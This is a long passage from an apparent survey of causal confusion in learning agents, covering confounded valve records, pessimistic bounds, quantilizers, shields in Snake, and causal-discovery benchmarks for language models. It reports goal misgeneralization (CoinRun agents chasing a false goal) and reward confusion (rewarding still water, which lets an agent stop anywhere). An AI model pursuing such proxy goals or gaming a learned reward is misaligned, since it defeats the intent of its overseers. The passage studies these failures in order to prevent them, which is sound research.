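In every row, even a low estimate for the open valve is above a high estimate for the closed one. The valve does nothing, but more records only increase the pessimistic method's confidence that opening it helps.

The penalty covers only the error from a limited sample, but confounding inflates the estimate for the open valve by 18 points at any sample size. Two standard errors equal 18 points only with about 20 records, and even then the agent prefers the open valve.

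Pessimism can also lead an agent to choose an action that is merely correlated with the outcome when a bolder agent would have chosen one that causes it. Suppose an engineer repaired the machine before ten randomly selected runs, and nine of them had good output. The recorded average for repairs is 90%, but the lower limit is only 71%, which is less than the valve's 75%. The pessimist opens the valve and gets 60% good output, while an agent that picks the action with the highest average repairs the machine and gets 90%. The pessimist would have chosen the repair if the record had shown 18 good runs out of 20. Such problems can easily arise because records mostly show what people habitually did, and often leave out their reasons.

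### Assuming the worst about hidden causes

To protect against confounding, a lower limit has to allow for what hidden causes may have done. The algorithm in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this by considering the occasions on which the demonstrator took a different action. The record can't show what action x would have achieved on those occasions, so the algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward, m. For a single decision, the limit is

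L(x) = P(x) × (recorded average for x) + P(not x) × m

where P(x) is how often the demonstrator took action x. In problems with many steps, the algorithm also assumes that the untaken action would have led to the worst next state. It estimates this by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest value.

In tests on twelve Atari games, the algorithm beat a standard deep learning method in every game where the demonstrator could see more than the learner. In the version of Pong that hides the opponent, the learned policy responded only to the ball and its own paddle.

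For the valve, this gives the worst cases calculated earlier, 39% open and 21% closed. An agent that picks the action with the higher worst case therefore still opens the valve. Its estimate is now safe, since it expects at least 39% and gets 60%, but it still wrongly prefers opening the valve.

This kind of limit also penalizes actions the demonstrator rarely took. If an action always succeeded but the demonstrator took it only 5% of the time, its limit is 5%. If the demonstrator took another action the other 95% of the time and it succeeded only 10% of the time, its limit is 9.5%. The agent will choose the second action, and unlike the pessimist with two standard errors, it won't change its choice if the record grows.

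An agent can be less cautious if it has some idea of how strong the hidden causes are. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that hidden causes multiply or divide the odds of choosing an action by at most a number Γ, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the factory, the odds of opening the valve are even overall, 4 to 1 on a healthy machine and 1 to 4 on an unhealthy one, so the right value of Γ is 4. The agent can't learn this value from the record, so it has to rely on somebody who knows how the operators work.

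If Γ is 4, good results from an open valve could be at most four times rarer in the runs where the operators closed it than in the runs where they opened it. That means a success rate of at least 78%/4 = 19.5%. Always opening the valve would then guarantee 0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × 19.5%, or about 49%. The same reasoning, applied to bad results as well, gives the other rows:

| Assumed Γ | Guaranteed good output with the valve always open | Compared with the operators' 60% |
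|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | +18 points |
| 2 | 67% | +7 points |
| 3 | 56% | −4 points |
| 4 | 49% | −11 points |
| No limit | 39% | −21 points |

Hess and colleagues extend their method to cases where a new policy must improve on an existing one, such as the standard treatment in medicine. Under that rule, the agent changes the operators' practice only if it assumes a Γ below about 2.6. A change would gain nothing on this machine, but the rival machine has the same record and a valve that does raise good output from 42% to 78%. There, an agent that assumes Γ = 4 loses 18 percentage points of good output in every run and can never discover the mistake from its record.

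Hess and colleagues calculate sharp limits, the tightest that are valid under their assumption, and warn that looser limits produce policies more conservative than necessary. Their method outperformed earlier ones in their experiments with synthetic and real data.

Better measurements can make the worst-case assumption unnecessary. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines several incomplete datasets and uses instrumental variables or recorded traces of the hidden cause to calculate the causal effect itself. A log of engine temperatures, for example, might be one such trace of the machine's health. Pessimism then only has to cover sampling error, so the agent's loss can shrink as the record grows. The method relies on assumptions about how these variables are related, which the data can't fully confirm.

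Worst-case limits can also reduce the number of experiments an agent needs if somebody later lifts the ban on acting. Part of Bareinboim and colleagues' framework covers agents that start from confounded records and then experiment. In the factory, the record alone shows that always opening the valve would give at most 89% good output, so an agent that knows repairs give 90% doesn't need to test the valve as an alternative.

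### Copying the people in the record

An agent can avoid judging causes by imitating the people in the record. If it sees everything they saw and copies them faithfully, it will get the same results on average in the same circumstances, even if they were wrong about why their actions worked and the agent has no model of the causes.

The guarantee weakens when the copy has less information than the original players. In a longer version of the hockey example, a player who doesn't shoot has a 50% chance of keeping possession and getting another opportunity to shoot. The original players score in a quarter of the attacks that get close to the goal. A copy with information about its own health does equally well. A copy based on the coach's records shoots half the time, regardless of health, and scores in only a sixth of the attacks. Anyone who interpreted those records as causal would expect it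 to score in a third.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a condition on the causal graph that determines when an imitator can match an expert despite seeing different things. With some knowledge of how the reward works, the imitator can sometimes do better than the expert. An imitator can learn to respond to the wrong cue even when it sees everything the expert saw.

To do better than the people in the record, an agent usually has to depart from what they did, and then its mistakes about causes matter again. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting such departures. An agent that only maximizes profit on the stock market might cause a crash because nobody told it that crashes are bad. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions a reference policy might take by their estimated value and picks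 at random from the top fraction q.

With q = 10%, the quantilizer never takes an action more than ten times as often as the reference policy does. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (expected c under the reference policy) / q

If the reference policy causes a crash once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes one at most once in 1,000. This holds even if nobody can describe the crash in advance or understands what causes it. The cap also limits the benefits, because a valuable action that the reference policy takes once in 1,000 decisions can't make up more than 1% of the quantilizer's choices. The bound applies only to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of five steps separately could follow a particular sequence 100,000 times as often as the reference policy. It can avoid this by ranking whole plans and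 choosing once.

Hidden information can make the bound less protective than it appears. In 100 factory runs, the operators open the valve on an unhealthy machine about 10 times, which risks a burst pipe. A quantilizer with q = 50% that can't see the machine's health will rank opening the valve first and do it in every run, including about 50 on unhealthy machines. That is five times the operators' number, although the formula appears to limit it to twice. The formula still holds, but the reference policy here is a copy of the operators that lacks the health information they used to be safer. This copy opens the valve at random in half the runs, and so on about 25 unhealthy machines.

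### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

An agent that stays close to recorded data can behave well even when it is given the wrong goal. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2023) found that on many standard datasets, offline learners performed well and safely even when trained with rewards that were zero everywhere or the exact opposite of the true ones. Agents that learn by acting are known to be much more sensitive to errors in the reward.

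A pessimistic agent assigns low value to situations that the record doesn't cover, so it learns to stay in familiar ones over the long term. If a walking robot's record stops whenever the robot falls, the agent has an incentive to stay upright whatever its reward. Li proved that for suitable datasets, an agent can learn a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward in a given class, even if the class doesn't include the true reward. Developers could use this tendency to stay in familiar situations by choosing which behaviour to put in the record.

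This result complicates the evidence from such benchmarks, because an agent that does equally well with the reward reversed can't have succeeded by learning which actions bring reward. Li argued that researchers should take this into account when interpreting their results.

Pessimism protects only against actions that lead to situations the record covers poorly. In the factory, the record covers both valve positions thoroughly and each run is a single decision, so neither position leads to such a situation. If opening the valve really did improve output, and somebody trained the agent with good and bad output swapped, the agent would close the valve in every run and pessimism would not prevent it.

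## Simulation experiments on trained agents

The factory's valve can be analysed on paper, but nobody can work out by hand what a neural network will learn from thousands of images. Researchers therefore train agents in simulations where two things go together, then separate the two in a test to see which one the agents follow. Most of these experiments vary how narrow an agent's experience is. They provide only indirect evidence about caution, because habit or a monotonous environment can also narrow experience. Experiments with shields test caution directly by comparing restricted agents with free ones. Much of the evidence dates from before 2025 and comes from small networks in simple games, though some newer studies have found similar problems.

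### A driver that brakes when the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's next action very well. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives well.

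This is causal confusion, in which a trained policy relies on a correlate instead of the cause. What happened the moment before is the confounder, because it affects both the light and what the driver does next.

To measure the problem, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to an imitator's input in five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. A second imitator had the same network and demonstrations, but its input did not include the previous action.

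Both imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. Once they were in control, the one with more information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or never did as well. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better but earned less reward. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues also tried a two-legged walking robot, and the imitator with more information didn't improve with more demonstrations.

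They point to the same pattern in results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Two networks learned to drive in a realistic video game, and one of them also saw where the car had just been:

| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without them | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

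The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, but the network that performed better on recordings drove little more than half as far as the other. Testing on more recordings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they would contain the same correlation.

Statistical analysis of the recordings didn't help either. In MountainCar, the two true causes share 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shares 0.65. A standard test for causes measures how much of this information remains after accounting for the previous moment. All three figures then fall below 0.03 bits, so none of the three would count as a cause under this test. The test assumes faithfulness, which fails here because the car's previous state and action fully determine its present state.

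### Repairing the imitator with a few trials

To repair the problem, de Haan and colleagues test different guesses about which inputs cause the expert's action. MountainCar has three inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, so there are eight possible guesses. They first train one network on the demonstrations, hiding a random set of inputs each time, so that it can act on any guess. They then run the network for an episode using one guess, record the total reward, and repeat, using the totals to estimate how much each input helps. They run more episodes with promising guesses.

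In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. A rival method, which learns by matching its own behaviour to the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which allows more than a billion possible subsets of these numbers. The method remained practical because it estimated each number's contribution separately. It closed the performance gap in two games and narrowed it in the third.

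The researchers can also ask the expert what to do in situations where the selections disagree most. A small number of questions improved the imitator in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert about situations the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to get similar results.

Both repairs work best when each input has a separate meaning. After the researchers blended MountainCar's three inputs mathematically, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with questions.

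A ban on acting would rule out both repairs. The first requires running the network with selections that include the brake light, and on a real road some of those runs would end in a crash. The second also starts by letting the network act, so that the researchers can find situations to ask about.

Other methods need less freedom to explore but more prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat their previous action. Its remedy works entirely offline because the designers already know which correlate to remove. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on even more prior knowledge in an experiment with twelve inputs, eight of them spurious. One agent saw all twelve and the other saw only the four that mattered, and the test replaced the spurious inputs with noise. The paper calls withholding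 them "remarkably effective", but the noise couldn't have affected an agent that never saw those inputs. The experiment doesn't show how an agent could identify the four relevant inputs by itself.

A third option is to choose only how each episode starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this intervention to decide which inputs to hide, without consulting the expert or knowing the reward. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the method never hides a real cause. It may leave some correlates visible, but choosing the starting states reduces how many. They applied the method to two simple simulated systems, a pole balancing on a cart and a reaching arm.

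*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some general-purpose robot policies still have this problem, tying their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignoring the instruction. It describes causal confusion as an ongoing hazard because, apart from the expensive option of asking an expert during training, each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another case. The paper also mentions an earlier work that denied that imitators confuse causes and attributed their failures to feedback from their own actions, which takes them into situations unlike the recordings. Under both accounts, an imitator would score well on recordings and drive poorly, so those two measurements can't settle the dispute.

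### Confusion in agents that act for themselves

An agent that learns by acting can see what influenced its own choices, which according to Schulte and Poupart protects it from confounding. It can still mistake a correlate for a cause if it explores too little. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that many algorithms make this mistake, including some with a strong guarantee known as PAC-MDP. The guarantee limits how many steps an agent is likely to spend acting clearly worse than the best policy. But it applies only to the environment the agent learns in, and if two variables always vary together there, relying on the wrong one does not lower the agent's performance. The paper's own exploration strategy, which tests causal hypotheses by acting, avoided confusion better than existing methods in a range of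 tasks.

Exploring at random may not be enough. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives roughly this example. An agent can earn a reward in either of two rooms, one near and one far. A lamp lights up in both rooms but fails 5% of the time. A bell always rings in the near room and never in the far one. The agent can reach the near room in one step, but to reach the far room it must choose the same one of two actions eleven times in a row.

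An agent that acts at random reaches the far room in about one episode out of a thousand. Predicting the reward from the bell is then wrong about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for the lamp, so a model that minimizes its errors will rely on the bell. If the agent goes to the far room on purpose, it gets the reward without hearing the bell, and the lamp then predicts the reward better.

Volodin and colleagues reward an agent for seeking evidence against its own causal model. If A causes B in the model, the agent is rewarded for making A high while B is low. In a small grid world with keys, chests and food, this produced better causal models than acting at random or pursuing the ordinary reward. A safety rule that keeps an agent in familiar situations would forbid many of these tests.

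Agents can also create a correlation through their own habits, which Suau and colleagues call policy confounding. In their maze with two coloured goals, the agents no longer needed the starting signal once they had settled on their routes. Their second environment, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. An agent that always fetches the key first can infer from its position near the door that it has the key. If an episode starts near the door, the agent goes to the door without the key.

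The researchers varied how much old or random experience the agents learned from. PPO, a standard algorithm, trains only on what its current policy does. DQN, another standard algorithm, also trains on a store of earlier experience. In the maze, ice then pushed the agents off their usual routes:

| Agent | Experience used in training | Performance on ice |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy only | Fell once the agent had settled on its routes |
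| PPO | Current policy, with 20% of actions replaced at random | Did not fall |
| DQN | Last 100,000 steps | Stayed optimal |
| DQN | Last 10,000 steps | Fell |
| DQN | Last 10,000 steps, with 10% random actions throughout | Did not fall |

The last two rows come close to a test of restricted exploration. The agents differed only in whether they kept taking random actions or stopped after 20,000 steps, and the ones that stopped became dependent on the correlate. But nothing in the maze was dangerous, so the result shows the harm from stopping exploration, whatever the reason. Random actions also failed to solve the problem in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems often can't allow random actions, and that too much randomness changes which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should keep further from a cliff.

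A technical change can help without any extra exploration. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, returned to the same three environments and changed the quantity that the agents learn from. Some agents learned from Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. Others learned from the advantage, which subtracts an average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here Φ(s) is the part of the situation the agent considers, and V(Φ(s)) is the average value of all situations that look the same to it. Suppose an agent in Key2Door considers only its location and so far picks the better action half the time. It has the key in 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door. Moving to the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent that learns from these raw figures strengthens the move when it has the key and changes nothing when it doesn't. The average value of the cell is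 0.695, so the advantages are +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Visits without the key are rarer, but they now count strongly against the move, which gives the agent a reason to check for the key.

In all three environments, PPO agents that learned from advantages did well even away from their usual routes, while agents that learned from raw values did badly. Most versions of PPO also rescale the advantages in each batch of data. When Suau added this step, the failure returned, which may explain why PPO had failed in the earlier study. Larger batches helped in two environments but had little effect in the maze. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and says the method doesn't guarantee an agent will learn the true causes. The comparison also shows that equally free agents can differ in how much they depend on a correlate.

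### How many exceptions break a false association

An offline learner can't search for exceptions to a correlation, but its dataset may already contain some. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, built three datasets in which a correlate usually gives the right answer. One involves traffic lights in a grid world, another involves a maze whose goal is usually in the same place, and the third involves a racing game in which successive actions are very similar.

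Training normally draws examples from the record at random. Gupta and colleagues also tried drawing more of the examples with large prediction errors, or those on which several copies of the network disagreed. Confusion decreased during training either way, but significantly faster when the algorithm favoured these examples.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose exceptions make up 1% of a record and the network trains on batches of 32 examples. If the examples are drawn at random, about 28% of batches contain at least one exception. If each exception is ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary example, this rises to 95%. Changing how examples are sampled cannot help if the record contains no exceptions.

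The learner in this study used a pessimistic method that stays close to the recorded actions. It still confused correlates with causes, which fits the argument that a penalty for scarce data doesn't protect against every kind of correlate. But the experiment varied the sampling, not the degree of pessimism, so it can't show whether a less pessimistic learner would have done better or worse.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, is the best-known test of how varied an agent's experience has to be. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents ignored the coin.

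The exceptions don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Without such variety, even extensive training may not help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in only 59% of new levels where the coin was placed randomly. It may have collected many of those coins only because they were on its way.

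The agents in CoinRun could move freely but couldn't move the coin, so exploring a level more thoroughly would not have separated the coin from the end of the level. These experiments test the effect of narrow data rather than caution, although a safety rule that restricted an agent to one kind of level could have the same effect.

A more recent study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), tested whether such agents are merely incompetent in unfamiliar levels. They did well in levels where the intended goal and the false one coincide. Where the two differ, the agents that scored badly on the intended goal scored well on the false one, although the researchers had never used the false goal in training. The agents had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the false goal.

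Exceptions help less if the learner rarely gets to use them. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied systems that learn what to reward from preferences between recordings. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when it stops, so still water usually means the agent has reached the goal. A system can wrongly learn to reward still water, which lets an agent earn the reward by stopping anywhere. In other tasks, a false cue gave the right answer in 90% of training cases.

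Their method picks the recordings expected to be most informative and places each one in a complete ranking, so a few answers determine many comparisons. With the same number of questions, it raised the average score from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with a row of lava, mostly because fewer of the five runs learned the false goal. The method made little difference in two of the six tasks, and the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Choosing informative questions doesn't always help. Another method, which chose the most informative single pairs, scored 7.3 on the simplest task, compared with 12.9 for ordinary training.

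### Training with a shield and taking it away

A shield that blocks unsafe actions is a form of caution, unlike the false cues in CoinRun, and researchers can measure its effect by training one agent with a shield and one without. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison in a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent, and loses if it crashes into the other snake or itself. At each crossing, the shield uses a model of the game to calculate how likely each direction is to lead to a collision soon. A strict shield blocks directions with a risk above 1%, and a permissive one blocks only those with a risk above 50%.

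Shielded agents earned more reward during training, because the shield prevented many of their losses. The researchers worried that the agents would never learn why the blocked turns were dangerous, so they also tried "informed" shields, which gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. They then tested each trained agent in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the strict one. These are the wins of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks:

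| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent that had trained without one won 172 more games than the agent that had trained with a strict shield and no penalties. That gap is too large to be due to chance differences between games, though other training runs might produce a larger or smaller one. A second agent, rewarded for collecting apples and keeping its distance, showed the same pattern. After shielded training, it had more collisions once the shield was removed.

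The shielded agents had not learned that certain turns cause collisions, because they had never taken those turns. Their experience also contained a misleading correlation between approaching the other snake and good outcomes, which held only while the shield blocked the fatal turn. Könighofer and colleagues note that an unsafe action may therefore look like a safe alternative to the agent.

The penalties narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield punishes turns that could lead to a collision several steps later. An agent without a shield is punished when it crashes, which makes the connection easier to learn. The strict shield with penalties led to 35 more unshielded wins than the permissive one, but that difference could be due to chance.

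A newer study seems to favour shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a grid without meeting an opponent on patrol. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the opponent caught it, with a small penalty for every step. On average over five runs, shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while agents without a shield kept getting caught throughout training and their rewards stayed low.

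In a second environment, agents had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents without a shield did learn to earn a reasonable reward, but they kept slipping into the lava. Two shields with different risk limits prevented nearly all these accidents and led to high rewards early in training.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield to test what the agents had learned about danger. Pranger and Könighofer kept it on, so their results show how well the agent and the shield perform together. Their shielded agents may have learned no more about avoiding the opponent than the Snake agents learned about avoiding collisions. The shield already contained that knowledge, because the researchers had computed the shield from a model of the environment that included the opponent's possible moves.

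The agents without a shield also differed in how much they learned from their mistakes. In Snake, the agent won 87% of its games unaided, so it had learned a good deal from its collisions. In the patrol environment, agents had plenty of accidents but didn't learn a workable strategy from them, though a different algorithm or longer training might have succeeded. An agent that is free to make mistakes therefore has the chance to learn what causes harm, but it won't necessarily do so.

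Pranger and Könighofer didn't test their shield-trained agents with the shield removed, so it is unknown whether those agents would have done better or worse than the ones trained without one. This matters if a designer plans to use a shield only during training. Könighofer and colleagues advise keeping the shield on after training, based on the Snake evidence.

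## Tests of language model agents that must choose experiments

Unlike the Snake agents, which learned by playing, a language model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and in this respect its training resembles offline learning. Developers then give the model tools and let it act, so it may have to work out causes in situations it has only read about. How well it does this depends partly on which experiments its users allow and partly on whether it chooses good ones.

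### Learning about causes by reading

The forum post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* argues that training ever larger models on fixed datasets may leave them confused about causes. In its example, someone wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines. A model that doesn't observe the weather learns that shorts predict ice cream.

Suppose that people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 10% of the time otherwise. If 70% of the people in shorts in the records were in sunshine, the model will predict a 66% chance that someone in shorts buys ice cream. In a cloudier place, where only 30% of them are in sunshine, the correct chance is 34%, and more records from the same mix of places won't correct the prediction. The error gets worse if the model has to act, because persuading people to wear shorts won't sell ice cream. The post leaves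 open whether a little further training, in which the model acts and sees the results, would correct the error.

One commenter objected that text contains many explanations of causes, and that people also learn most of their science from reading. Another replied that babies constantly run experiments, which language models can't do. A third suggested that larger models compress their data better, so they should eventually replace a false link between shorts and ice cream with the simpler explanation that involves the sun. But that commenter was very unsure, and compression can't help when two explanations fit the data equally well, as they do in the valve records without the health column.

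*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can learn how to experiment from recordings of an expert's experiments. The expert set each of five variables in turn, then used the results to choose the best way to raise one of them. No recording included a system in which variable D affected variable E.

The researchers then tested the trained network on systems in which E depended mainly on D. The network ran its own experiments, found the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of rules based on correlations. But it had to experiment during the test, because watching the new system wasn't enough.

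They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text. In a simple game, the model had to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Four worked examples in the prompt covered two of the three properties. The model could then experiment successfully when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are as informative about causes to someone who reads about it as to the person who ran it. A model that is banned from acting during training may therefore still learn how to experiment, as long as other people have recorded their experiments. A ban on acting later, when the model meets an unfamiliar system, is more serious. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that active learning usually works better than passive learning, and that confounding remains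 a problem for passive learners.

### Buying evidence on a budget

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well current language models choose experiments. They ran 13 models from five companies through 6,727 simulated tasks, 3,802 with linear effects and 2,925 with nonlinear ones. In each task, the agent has to find the variables that directly affect an outcome and estimate how strong each effect is. The variables have random names, so the agent can't rely on facts it has read.

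The agent has a fixed budget for gathering evidence. It can collect observations or run an experiment, which uses more of the budget. In an experiment, it chooses which variables to set and what values to give them in each of two randomly selected groups.

To find direct causes, the agent usually needs controlled experiments, which vary one candidate cause and hold the others fixed. Suppose A affects the outcome only through B. If the agent changes A without holding B fixed, the outcome changes, which makes A look like a direct cause. If the agent changes A while holding B fixed, the outcome stays the same, which shows that A is not a direct cause.

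Many of the detailed tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks when the researchers gave it results from controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 when the results came from uncontrolled experiments. In another test, when they showed it the causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in any of the 15 tasks.

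Two changes to the rules improved results on the linear tasks, but in very different ways. The starting figures differ because these were separate tests:

| Change | Tasks with exactly the right causes | Tasks with a controlled experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 125 times larger | 17% → 78% | 0% → 15% |
| Limit on the size of each purchase | 21% → 64% | 22% → 73% |

With more money, the agent tested more variables but still rarely held the others fixed. On the smallest budget, 90% of its errors involved variables it had never tested. On the largest, there were no such errors, and 81% of the remaining ones involved variables it had tested without controlling the others. (Only 16 errors remained, so that percentage is rough.)

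These errors are less serious than they may seem. If an agent sets a variable in randomly chosen groups and the outcome changes, the variable probably affects the outcome, even if only through another variable. The benchmark counts it as an error to call such an indirect cause direct. But an agent whose only goal was to improve the outcome could still use the variable successfully, as long as nothing blocked the path between them.

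### A restriction that improved experiments

The limit on purchases shows that a restriction can improve causal learning. It caps how much data the agent can buy at once but lets it set the same variables as before. This gives the agent more chances to run a different experiment, including a controlled one.

The best limit was close to the number of samples needed for one reliable test. Liu and colleagues calculate this number as

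n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With a noise variance of 0.1 and a smallest effect of 0.5, n is 6.4. In their experiment the number was 6.58, and agents did best with a limit of 7. Choosing the limit this way requires knowing roughly how noisy the outcome is and how small an effect could matter, so the researchers were in effect making part of the agent's plan. Limits below the best one gave worse results.

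Written advice also helped three models that never ran controlled experiments on their own. When the prompt included a five-step procedure, they ran between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per task and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of a fixed set of fifteen tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and got all fifteen right. Two other models also ran them without being told to but got only 60% and 53% right, so running controlled experiments doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

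On the nonlinear tasks, the agent has to estimate how the outcome changes across a whole range of values. Most of the newer models ran controlled experiments there without advice. The table gives medians for some of the models, with an error of zero meaning a perfect estimate:

| Model | Advice in the prompt | Controlled experiments per task | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 9 | 0.05 |
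| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 8 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 7 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | No | 1 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Yes | 7 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 9 | 0.25 |

The advice explicitly told the agents to hold the other variables fixed, so the rise in controlled experiments shows that weaker models can follow this instruction, not that they would think of it on their own. A larger budget also raised the median number of controlled experiments on these tasks from 4 to 14. A simple program written by the researchers still beat the agents at every budget. At the smallest budget, it found exactly the right causes in 82% of tasks, compared with about 10% for the agents.

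### Tasks that need no experiments

Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors on linear tasks to poorly designed or missing experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made most of these errors, so the figure reflects that model more than newer ones. The figure also doesn't account for what an agent could have learned from the observations it had collected.

To check how much this matters, the researchers analysed those observations themselves and gave the agents credit for the answers. The share of errors due to missing or inadequate evidence fell to 31%. In 65% of cases, the agent had the evidence it needed but drew no conclusion from it. Basic statistical tools addressed this weakness. With four of them, an agent on the smallest budget outperformed one without tools on a budget 125 times larger.

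The linear tasks don't require experiments. A program that used only observations found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials, with a fifth of the standard budget. Six language models tried tasks of the same kind with larger budgets and permission to experiment, and together succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts.

Observation is enough because the benchmark has no hidden causes. The agent can see every variable, so it can always use statistical adjustment to separate a variable's effect from the influence of the others, as an analyst can with the valve when the records include machine health. Some tasks forbid setting certain variables, but a competent analyst could still work out their effects from the observations.

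A ban on setting a variable would matter much more if there were hidden causes. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent could still measure the variable's effect by setting it. Under a ban, adjustment would give a biased answer that the agent could not correct. The study's results therefore show how well models use experiments, but not how much harm a ban would do when experiments are necessary.

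### Permission to experiment without the skill

The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (September 2026) compares agents that can run experiments to agents that can only observe. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graphs of four to seven variables, with only 15 to 50 observations per task and barely enough experiments to find every arrow. The agents had to submit the whole graph and were scored by F1, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the agent found.

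| Method | Score from observation only | Score with experiments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

The classical algorithm finds links by testing for independence, then experiments on the variable with the most links of unknown direction. Experiments tripled its score but did not improve the scores of the two language models. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with experiments, apparently because it sometimes replaced correct arrows with wrong ones after seeing new data.

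A program that drew random graphs without looking at the data scored 23.6%, about the same as GPT-5.4. Random guessing scores this high because the benchmark's graphs have many arrows, so some guesses are correct. The benchmark's designers therefore treat the results as a check on their test and plan to use sparser graphs.

About two thirds of the arrows the algorithm submitted were right, but it found only a third of the true ones. The two language models made different errors, submitting more wrong arrows. Giving them tools for statistical tests made them more cautious, so they ran fewer experiments and submitted fewer arrows, and their scores fell. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, by contrast, statistical tools helped a great deal. The tasks differ in several ways that might explain this, including how much data the agents have and whether they need the whole graph.

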